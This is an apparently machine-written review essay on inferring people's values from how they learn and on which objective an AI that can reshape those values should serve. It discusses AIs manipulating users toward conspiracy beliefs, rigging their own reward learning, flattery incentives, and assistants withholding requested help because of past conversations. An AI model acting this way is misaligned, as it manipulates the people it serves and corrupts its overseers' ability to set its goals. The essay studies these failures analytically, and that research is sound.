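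An AI that orders frog legs for her does well in every case. But if the kitchen runs out and the AI orders eel instead, she gets a reward of 0.9, 0 or 1, and the AI can't tell which from her past orders. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise note that knowing someone's best option may not be very useful in practice, and that one may want a reward function that still leads to good results in a different environment.

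Now suppose that Marge is a Boltzmann learner and that, over many Fridays, she orders frog legs 60% of the time, eel 30% and snails 10%. The observer can work backwards from these frequencies:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log [p(a)/p(b)]

If β is 2, frog legs are more rewarding than eel by 0.35, and eel is more rewarding than snails by 0.55. The formula gives only the differences between rewards, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards in advance. They prove that the observer's average error then shrinks towards zero. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster. The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every option, and it is weak for options the learner rarely chooses.

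The observer also has to know β. If β is 1 instead of 2, the same orders imply differences of 0.69 and 1.10. The observer can't tell from Marge's orders whether she has weak preferences that she follows carefully or strong ones that she follows carelessly. Under this method, every plate of snails also counts as evidence of how much she likes snails, even if she ordered it to please a friend.

When the learner moves between situations, the observer recovers each action's value, counting the rewards that come later. Treating these values as rewards would mistake means for ends.

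For Boltzmann learners, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can predict the choice probabilities that R* implies with a total error of at most about β√(nT) for n options. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They make a similar conjecture for learners that move between situations. Their proved results already limit this error somewhat, because nearly correct rewards imply nearly correct probabilities, but these results have the same weakness about rare choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary at random.

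All these results treat the reward function as the target of inference and assume that the learner's behaviour comes to reflect it. For such a learner, the present policy, the reward function and the limit of reward learning end up favouring the same dish, so the theorems can't be used to decide which of the three a person's values are. The theorems also don't apply to the version of Marge who never moves on from chicken, for whom the three don't all favour the same dish.

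### Evidence from the course of learning

An observer who knows more about how someone learns can use the path to their final choice as evidence. Guo and colleagues consider learners whose method the observer knows. One such learner tries all its options equally often and drops an option when its average reward falls clearly below the best. After n tries of each, "clearly" means by at least

2√(2 log T / n)

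so the moment when the learner drops an option reveals roughly how much worse it is. With T = 10,000, an option that survives 400 tries is about 0.43 worse than the best, and one that survives 1,600 tries is about 0.21 worse. If Marge learned this way, she would give up snails long before eel, or the reverse, and the observer would know what to order when the frog legs ran out.

What an observer can infer depends on how the person learns. A learner that samples at random for a fixed period and then commits to the winner can also be a no-regret learner, but an observer can't tell from its choices how much worse the other options were. Efficient learners also leave less evidence about bad options, because they soon stop trying them. Guo and colleagues prove that if a learner is expected to try an option n times, no observer can guarantee an estimate of that option's reward with an average error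 below 1/(16√n).

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume instead that the learner always adjusts its policy in the direction that most quickly raises its expected reward. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Successive policies then satisfy

θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t G_t ω

where ω contains the weights, α_t is the learning rate and G_t describes how changing the policy would affect the features. The observer looks for the weights that best explain all the changes. In practice the observer must first estimate the policies from recorded behaviour, and poor estimates of G_t can cause errors that watching more steps won't remove.

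Suppose Marge first orders each dish a third of the time, then takes one such step with a learning rate of 1. If she also likes eel, her chances of ordering frog legs, eel and snails become about 37%, 36% and 27%. If she likes snails instead of eel, the last two figures swap. In either case she will eventually order frog legs nearly every time, but we can tell from her early changes which other dish she likes.

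*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about known features and trains a neural network to represent the reward, but it assumes that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it. The method groups consecutive stretches of behaviour into bundles and treats each bundle as if a single policy produced it. A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. The tests used simple simulated navigation problems.

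Whether people learn by following a gradient is uncertain. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) compares people with gradient-trained networks as they learn a rule that has exceptions. Both learned the rule before the exceptions, with similar strategies and learning curves. But according to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, the sudden jumps in animals' behaviour are hard to reconcile with how such networks learn.

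An observer can also try to infer what the learner currently believes. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study learners that choose each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. Suppose someone is equally unsure about two dishes, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. In one version of their model, choosing between the dishes 70% and 30% of the time implies that one seems better by 0.52. A split of 99% to 1% implies 2.3, and 99.9% to 0.1% implies 3.1. An error of one percentage point hardly matters at 70% but makes the estimate useless at 99.9%. The person's choices therefore become weaker evidence of how much better one dish seems as the person settles on a favourite.

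Petriconi and colleagues argue that, without further information, a learner's actions reveal nothing about reward beyond these beliefs. If Marge expects frog legs to be worth −1, their method is meant to recover the −1, not the 2. That is correct on Pober's theory, which ties desire to expected reward, but wrong if her values are what her reward function favours.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

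In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the observer, a robot, intervene. In each round, a person asks for one of several options, and the robot supplies either that one or another. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees. Their example is a robot that tidies the desk of someone who is still working out how they like it arranged.

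If the person already knows what they like, and asks for it more often than for anything else, the robot can supply their most frequent request. This can fail with a greedy learner, who always asks for whatever has seemed best so far. After an early disappointment with the better option, the person asks for the worse one, and the robot can keep supplying it forever. A more helpful robot occasionally supplies each of the other options so that the person learns what each is like. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often asks for whatever has the best average so far, the person and this robot choose worse options in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero.

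Better learners aren't always easier to help. Suppose Marge asks for the same dish again whenever a meal pleases her, and for a different dish at random whenever it doesn't. On her own, she would never settle on her favourite, because one bad meal would make her switch. But each request shows whether she liked her last meal, so a robot helping her can learn as efficiently as if it observed her enjoyment directly.

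Chan and colleagues tested trained robots on simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward when a robot helped.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model of the person | Robot that assumes the person already knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success and switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
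| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are unsure about, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans their exploration almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning was usually worse than no robot. The exception is the method in the fourth row, which researchers have used to model real people's choices, so the danger may be smaller in practice. A wrong model of how the person learns could also do harm. A robot trained to help people who repeat successes left the people in the top row 0.60 worse off.

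These simulations give everyone a fixed reward function, so any change in what a person asks for counts as a discovery. A robot that served Marge frog legs as an experiment would treat her growing fondness for them as information. If she thinks eating frogs is cruel, the same change would be value drift by her own standards. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk, and has the robot correct for this as a bias. But some people may endorse their own caution, and their choices alone don't show whether they do.

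### Inferring how a brain learns

These methods work only if the observer knows how the person learns, so one might try to infer the learning rule too. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues tried this with rats and mice in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020). They estimated how the animals' policies changed from one trial to the next, and divided the changes into learning and noise. For mice, a standard rule that follows the gradient of reward explained about 30% of the change. Adding an adjustable baseline for each part of the policy raised this to 92%, but the best-fitting updates no longer pointed in the direction that would most increase expected reward. If human learning is similar, methods like Ramponi and colleagues' could assign people the wrong rewards.

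In 2015, Sukbin Lim and colleagues used neural recordings to compare how neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains responded to new and familiar pictures. They inferred a learning rule in which connections weaken when the receiving neuron fires slowly and strengthen when it fires fast. Such an inference depends on a model of how changed connections would affect firing.

Recordings of brain activity can also show what learning has changed without showing how the change came about. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) followed mice for 15 days as they learned to pull a lever at a signal. The signal came to push their brain activity more strongly towards a response, but a push of a given strength was about as likely to be followed by a response as before. The researchers also trained an artificial network by backpropagation, a method that computes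 how each connection should change. The mice presumably had only occasional rewards to learn from, so even a perfect match between the network and the mice wouldn't identify the learning rule the mice used.

Deciding what to measure is also difficult. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) reports that the best measurements for summarising learning depend on a network's structure and learning rule. A researcher who doesn't know the rule may therefore not know which measurements would reveal it.

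### What a static brain scan omits

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fruit fly controlled by a model of 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections, copied from the wiring of a real fly's brain. The simulated fly walked, turned and groomed itself. But according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. The model therefore has a decision policy but no learning rule.

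Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a model has captured the animal's own policy. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) took a network based on a worm's wiring and trained a second network to turn its activity into a fly's walking. A worm's wiring can't explain how flies walk, so the training must have supplied much of the skill. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that maps of the fly's brain also don't record which connections excite and which inhibit, or where neurons connect electrically. Eon's model relies on machine learning to predict which chemical signals each neuron uses, according to Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*.

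For human brains, the obstacles are much larger. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that to map a brain's connections, researchers chemically fix the brain after death, slice it and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect, but little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires. Inferring function from structure remains an unsolved problem. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its neurons.

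Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it reproduces both a brain's behaviour and the causes of that behaviour. Their minimum standard includes full plasticity, with connections that grow and disappear. A single scan can't show these changes. Recordings from living brains can show some of them, but no method yet captures more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and even the longest recordings cover only a small fraction of a lifetime. Recordings alone are often not enough to determine how a model should work, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence neurons and observe the effects.

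Knowledge from other brains could fill some of the gaps. If human synapses all follow similar rules, an examiner could learn the rules in the laboratory and apply them to one person's scan. But the rules may depend on many details of that person's brain. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) reviews what influences how adult neurons change their connections, including recent and long-term activity, the size of existing synapses, the shape of the neuron and age.

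This matters most for views that depend on how a person would change. MetaEthical.AI, for example, assumes a complete causal model of each brain, which would have to include its plasticity. A person's standards for changing their values may leave traces in the brain's wiring, but someone would have to decode those traces. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, still describes decoding any non-trivial memory from a static map of the brain as a challenge.

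Even a scan that revealed a person's learned values exactly would not show how those values formed or how they would change with more experience. Suppose it showed that Marge's learned value for frog legs was 1.25. She might have tasted them twice, with a reward of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, and another plate would raise the value to 1.625. She might have tasted them once, with the same reward and a learning rate of 0.75, and another plate would raise it to about 1.81. Or the reward might be 1.25 and she might have eaten them for years, in which case another plate would change nothing. Her learned value after another plate would distinguish these cases, but the scan can only be done on a dead brain.

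## What an AI would do under each choice of target

Suppose an AI knew exactly how a person would judge each of its possible actions, both now and after any change the person might undergo. It would still need to know which of those judgements to serve. If its actions can change the person, its choice of target also affects who the person becomes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this situation using what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learner's task. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP adds a person whose scores can change. At time t the person is in a cognitive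 state θ_t, which includes their preferences, beliefs and mood, and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action a_t affects both the next situation and the next cognitive state, with probability

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here, the reward function R_θ is how a person in state θ would rate what the AI does, as far as the best available method of learning preferences could tell. "Ratings" is a less confusing word for it, because "reward function" can also mean the brain's evaluation that drives learning. A person in one state can also rate what the AI should do when they are in another. For example, a sober man can have firm opinions about what a bartender should serve him once he is drunk.

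### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI decides at each step, say once a day, whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist, and if it doesn't, he returns to or remains his usual self. The usual Bob rates a day without conspiracy theories at 10 and a day with them at −100, including days when he would be a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist rates a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100.

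Suppose the AI will run for ten days. The table compares never showing Bob the theories with showing them every day.

| Ratings that count | Total if the AI never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day (real-time reward) | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob's at the start (initial reward) | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end (final reward) | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

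An AI that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it runs for at least three days. Showing him the theories earns a reward of −100 on the first day, because Bob still has his original preferences, and 100 on each later day. Over two days this totals 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing, so the AI would leave him alone.

An AI that maximises final reward would change Bob even if it ran for a single day, because by the evening he would rate that day at 100 instead of 10. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI, told "Do what I want", had a similar incentive. Only the AI that follows Bob's initial ratings would leave him as he was.

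A defender of real-time reward might say that −100 is too mild. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first day low enough to outweigh all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob could then raise his ratings once he is a conspiracy theorist, and his earlier and later selves could keep adjusting their ratings to outweigh each other's. Preventing this would require a common scale for comparing a person's ratings at different times, and it is controversial whether one exists.

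### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The last column of the table shows which of the four views about where values lie is closest to each objective listed. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | What it does to the usual Bob over ten days | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings from the person at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | How the person decides now, read again at every step |
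| Final reward | High ratings from the person at the end | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Where learning leads, under any conditions |
| Initial reward | High ratings from the person at the start | Leaves him alone | How the person decides now, read once |
| Natural shifts reward | High ratings from the person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Where learning leads without the AI |
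| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time ratings, without altering how the person's cognitive states would have developed | Leaves him alone | How the person decides now |
| Myopic reward | A high rating for the next step only | Leaves him alone | How the person decides now |
| Privileged reward | High ratings from one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the chosen state | Where reflection leads, if the chosen state is an idealised one |
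| ParetoUD | Behaviour that every reachable cognitive state rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | None |

The view that values lie in how a person decides now fits four of these objectives, which give different results in Bob's case. Under this view, an examiner should read his present policy, but the view doesn't specify whether to read it again after the AI has changed it. The match is also loose because a rating isn't a disposition to act. Bob might click on a conspiracy theory that he would rate at −100 if asked. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective, and they usually count clicks and similar signs of engagement.

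No objective in the table directly represents the view that values lie in what drives learning. One could privilege Bob's innate rewards, but they may not favour either side. If they include company and approval, for instance, he could get those from other conspiracy theorists as well as from his old friends.

Final reward is a poor version of the view that values lie where learning and reflection would lead, because it lets the AI choose the conditions for reflection, which holders of that view have to state. Under natural shifts reward, the condition is that the AI is absent, but people don't reliably improve when left alone. Carroll and colleagues list CEV under privileged reward, but their framework covers only cognitive states that the person could reach, and nobody can become as well informed as CEV requires.

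A DR-MDP fits worst with the view that values lie in a person's standards for changing their values. Suppose Bob thinks that people should form beliefs by weighing evidence. He would then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist because an AI controlled what he read, but he might accept a strange conclusion he reached through honest inquiry. In a DR-MDP, Bob can rate the AI's actions but not a change from one cognitive state to another in itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version could include such ratings.

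### Lock-in and the writer's curse

Initial reward works well for Bob because he starts out as his usual self. If the AI instead arrives when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will show him theories every day, as he wants. If he later recovers, it will show him more theories to turn him back, even though he now rates this at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term usually applied to whole societies. Relearning his ratings every month might not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he would ask each month to remain one.

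Another hypothetical case is a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants from ratings he gives while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot kept trying to satisfy those ratings, it would encourage the patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Serving someone's initial ratings can also change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit that they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI that serves his initial ratings motivates him to start writing. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates each further step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

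Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI. An AI that maximises final reward encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that he has returned to his old ambition when he gives the final evaluation. An AI that maximises real-time reward, which did badly in Bob's case, leaves Derek to his unfulfilled ambition.

It isn't obvious that Derek's later ratings should take priority, though. He said from the start that he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. If he now hates the life only because he is unhappy, he has learned nothing he hadn't already allowed for. If he has discovered that writing poems isn't what he expected, he is more like Marge after her first plate of frog legs, and his new opinion deserves more weight, even though his ratings would be −10 in both cases.

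### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energetic, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired.

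Many people who would forbid the AI to convert Bob would let it nudge Diana. But under an objective that depends only on the ratings and how they change, the AI must do the same thing in both cases. If there is a right answer for each, it depends on something besides the ratings and how they change.

One could try to add the missing information. Perhaps Diana wants to be someone who exercises, even when she is tired, while Bob has no wish to be a conspiracy theorist. The relevant difference would then be their standards for changing their values. Or perhaps it is how much control each has over the change, as Ammann's account of legitimate value change suggests. Carroll and colleagues don't deny that more information would help, but doubt anyone could obtain all of it for an AI that talks to millions of people about everything.

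Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Planning only two days ahead protects Bob. But a recommender system that considers only the next step will serve clickbait, which people rate highly until they become disillusioned with the whole service. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases in which the AI can change a person once, irreversibly. They prove that an AI that maximises real-time reward will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best possible average before it.

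ParetoUD is their own attempt at a safe objective. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total of the ratings that a person in state θ would give. Among the policies that qualify, the AI must choose one that it can't improve by some cognitive state's ratings without making it worse by another's. It may still influence people. If every version of Bob would be glad to learn first aid, the AI can teach him. But it can never show him conspiracy theories, since each day of them would cost his usual self 110, the difference between 10 and −100.

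For the same reason, it can never nudge Diana. An objection she would make in any one cognitive state the AI could bring about is enough to block an action, even if nobody would take that state seriously. Constrained real-time reward is just as cautious. It requires the AI to leave the development of cognitive states unchanged, and these include beliefs, so an AI tutor couldn't teach anyone anything.

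Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are very small, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

Developers make this choice even if they ignore it, because common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. For example, when people compare a chatbot's finished answers, they judge them after the answers have already influenced them. Training on these judgments is close to using final reward, and it gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter people or to sound more certain than it should.

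### Past and future selves

Derek and Bob change under an AI's influence, but people also change on their own. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of the man who remains as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks for her consent. She may feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man.

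An AI holding the document would refuse under initial reward and agree under real-time reward. The view that values lie in how a person decides now favours the middle-aged man once he is the person living now. The view that values lie in a person's standards gives no clear answer until someone decides whose standards count. By the young man's standards, the change is wrong, while the middle-aged man may see it as growing up.

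In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it for fast food. Most people would probably find it easier to overrule one evening's craving than twenty years of changed political opinions. How long a preference lasts and how much thought has gone into it seem to matter, as well as which preference came first.

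In 2019, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a compromise he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as the view that a rational choice follows a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

A simple version can be applied to Bob's ten days. Let w be the total weight of the selves he would have from the second day on, so that his first-day self has 1 − w, and let each self rate the whole period. If the AI never shows him conspiracy theories, all his selves give it 100, and so does any weighted combination of them. If it always shows them, the total is

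−1,000(1 − w) + 1,000w = 2,000w − 1,000

which is more than 100 when w is above 0.55. If his ten daily selves count equally, w is 0.9 and the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Equal weights favour whichever change the person would live with longest. To protect Bob, the AI would have to give less weight to selves that it had brought about by dubious means, and the weighting itself doesn't identify those.

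### Learning processes that an AI can't rig

An AI may also learn people's values while it acts, and its actions can then affect what it learns. If an AI plans to ask Bob for his values next week, it could change his answer by showing him conspiracy theories first. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a property that would remove some of this incentive.

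They treat a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything that has happened. For any policy π, one can then work out the reward function that the AI should expect to learn on average:

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

where h is a complete history and R a possible reward function. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, at the start and after anything that might happen along the way. The AI can still learn, but it can't push the result in a chosen direction.

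In one example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent names. The child would get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds.

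Suppose now that the mother is sure to say "banker", the father is sure to say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But by both the banker's standard and the doctor's, the child would have done better to become a banker without losing the point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to turn out worse than another by every reward function it might learn.

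They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", an agent with a riggable learning process avoided them and went for the money. By staying undecided between the two careers, it scored 4.9 points by its own count, but its score by the correct standard was −0.1.

An AI can still manipulate an unriggable process in some ways. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI will want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The AI ends up wanting the opposite of what it should, but the process is still unriggable because, whatever the AI does, it is equally likely to want a win for white or for black.

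A stricter requirement prevents this: the learning process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that what the AI learns depends only on facts its actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, an AI told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on.

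Under the counterfactual instruction, the AI would serve the values Bob would have had without it, much as it would under the natural shifts reward. This protects Bob from the AI's influence, but the AI would also have to ignore any value that someone came to hold through a good conversation with it.

Several of the possible targets are suitable for uninfluenceable learning. An AI can discover the state of Bob's brain on a given date, his innate rewards on that date, or the conclusion he would reach under stated conditions, but it can't alter them afterwards. It can influence the values he will form over his actual life, because it is part of that life. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out rigging therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, when they are most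 likely to make mistakes.

### Anchoring and feedback

An AI could also hold people's values back without trying to change anyone. Tomašev and colleagues model people whose assistants learn their values from past behaviour. A person's values move towards those that suit their changing circumstances, but also towards the assistant's slightly outdated picture of them. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person's values eventually lag behind by

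(v / w)(1 + p / q)

where w is how quickly the person adapts, p is how strongly the assistant pulls, and q is how quickly it updates its picture. Without the assistant the lag would be v/w. With the default settings for p and q, both 0.1, the assistant doubles it. If p were 0.5, the lag would be six times as long, though an assistant that also updated five times faster would bring it back to double.

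Tomašev and colleagues connect this result with Pettigrew's proposal. An assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to people's past selves and none to their future ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an assistant that reduces its influence and updates faster whenever a person's values no longer suit the circumstances. But such an assistant would have to know which values suit the circumstances, and values that suit a society needn't be good ones, nor do the researchers claim that they are.

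Anchoring may already happen on a small scale. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) collects 109 public reports from users. In some of them, an assistant cited earlier conversations as a reason to question or withhold what the user was now asking for. People tend to post about odd experiences, so these reports don't show how common the behaviour is.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examine feedback between an AI and a whole population. The AI learns from people's opinions and passes a summary back to them. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from the result. In the formal model, N − 1 people and one AI each estimate some quantity. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

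(N − 1) × (the AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

where a trust of 1 means treating someone's opinion as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

The model concerns beliefs about a matter of fact, so it applies to values only by analogy. It also leaves out corrective forces such as fact-checking. Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that secretly drew on their own opinions. On all four topics, most of them political, the group converged on an extreme position.

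Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a rough guide to their values, since someone who starts using it for work may mention fewer moral questions without having changed their mind about any.

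### Measured effects on people's values

Experiments give more direct evidence about individuals. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. In the second of three rounds, before giving advice, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values.

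Talking to an AI moved people towards personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with reading the text, mainly because achievement and power became more important to them. All three systems had a similar effect. The difference had almost disappeared by the next round, in which nobody used an AI. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, which may explain part of the effect.

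In Kiley and Vaisey's terms, the conversations seem to have changed the passing influences on people's answers rather than their settled baselines. That could still matter for an AI that serves people's values as they are at each moment. If it measured those values straight after a conversation, it would partly be measuring its own influence. A decision made in those few minutes, such as accepting the job, could also last for years.

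Deliberate persuasion can have longer effects. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob. Most people would welcome the result, but a committed conspiracy theorist asked beforehand might have rated the conversation at −100.

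### Fidelity and plasticity

Beren Millidge, who regards human values as mainly learned concepts, described a general trade-off in August 2026. Designers who give a powerful AI fixed values risk making today's moral errors permanent, but if they let its values develop freely, those values may drift until nobody today would recognise them as moral. An AI therefore needs to stay faithful to what people now care about while being flexible enough to improve on it.

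Millidge proposes locking in as little as possible. The AI would uphold a constitution that protects a minimum level of welfare and the conditions people need to go on thinking about morality, such as working institutions and freedom from domination. Within those limits, it would spread its confidence over many value systems and narrow the spread only as far as new arguments and moral experience required. It would leave people to do the reflecting, whereas an AI following CEV would simulate their reflection and act on the outcome.

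This comes closest to the view that values lie where reflection would lead, except that the AI never tries to reach that endpoint before people do. It also avoids some of the damage lock-in could do, because an AI that is unsure about values has a reason to keep options open. But Millidge deliberately does not specify what counts as moral experience or a good argument. An AI that could influence people would need to know whether a new opinion was evidence about morality or just the effect of its own persuasion.

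Bob's ratings show how much would depend on the constitution. Suppose the AI has equal confidence in the usual Bob and the conspiracy theorist, and maximises the average of their ratings. A day of conspiracy theories averages 0, while a day without them averages −45, because the conspiracy theorist dislikes missing them so much. The AI would therefore show Bob the theories, as it would whenever it gave the conspiracy theorist's ratings more than about 35% of its confidence. Only a rule in the constitution could protect him, perhaps one against changing people's minds by controlling what they see. Whoever wrote the constitution would also have to decide whether that rule let the AI nudge Diana.
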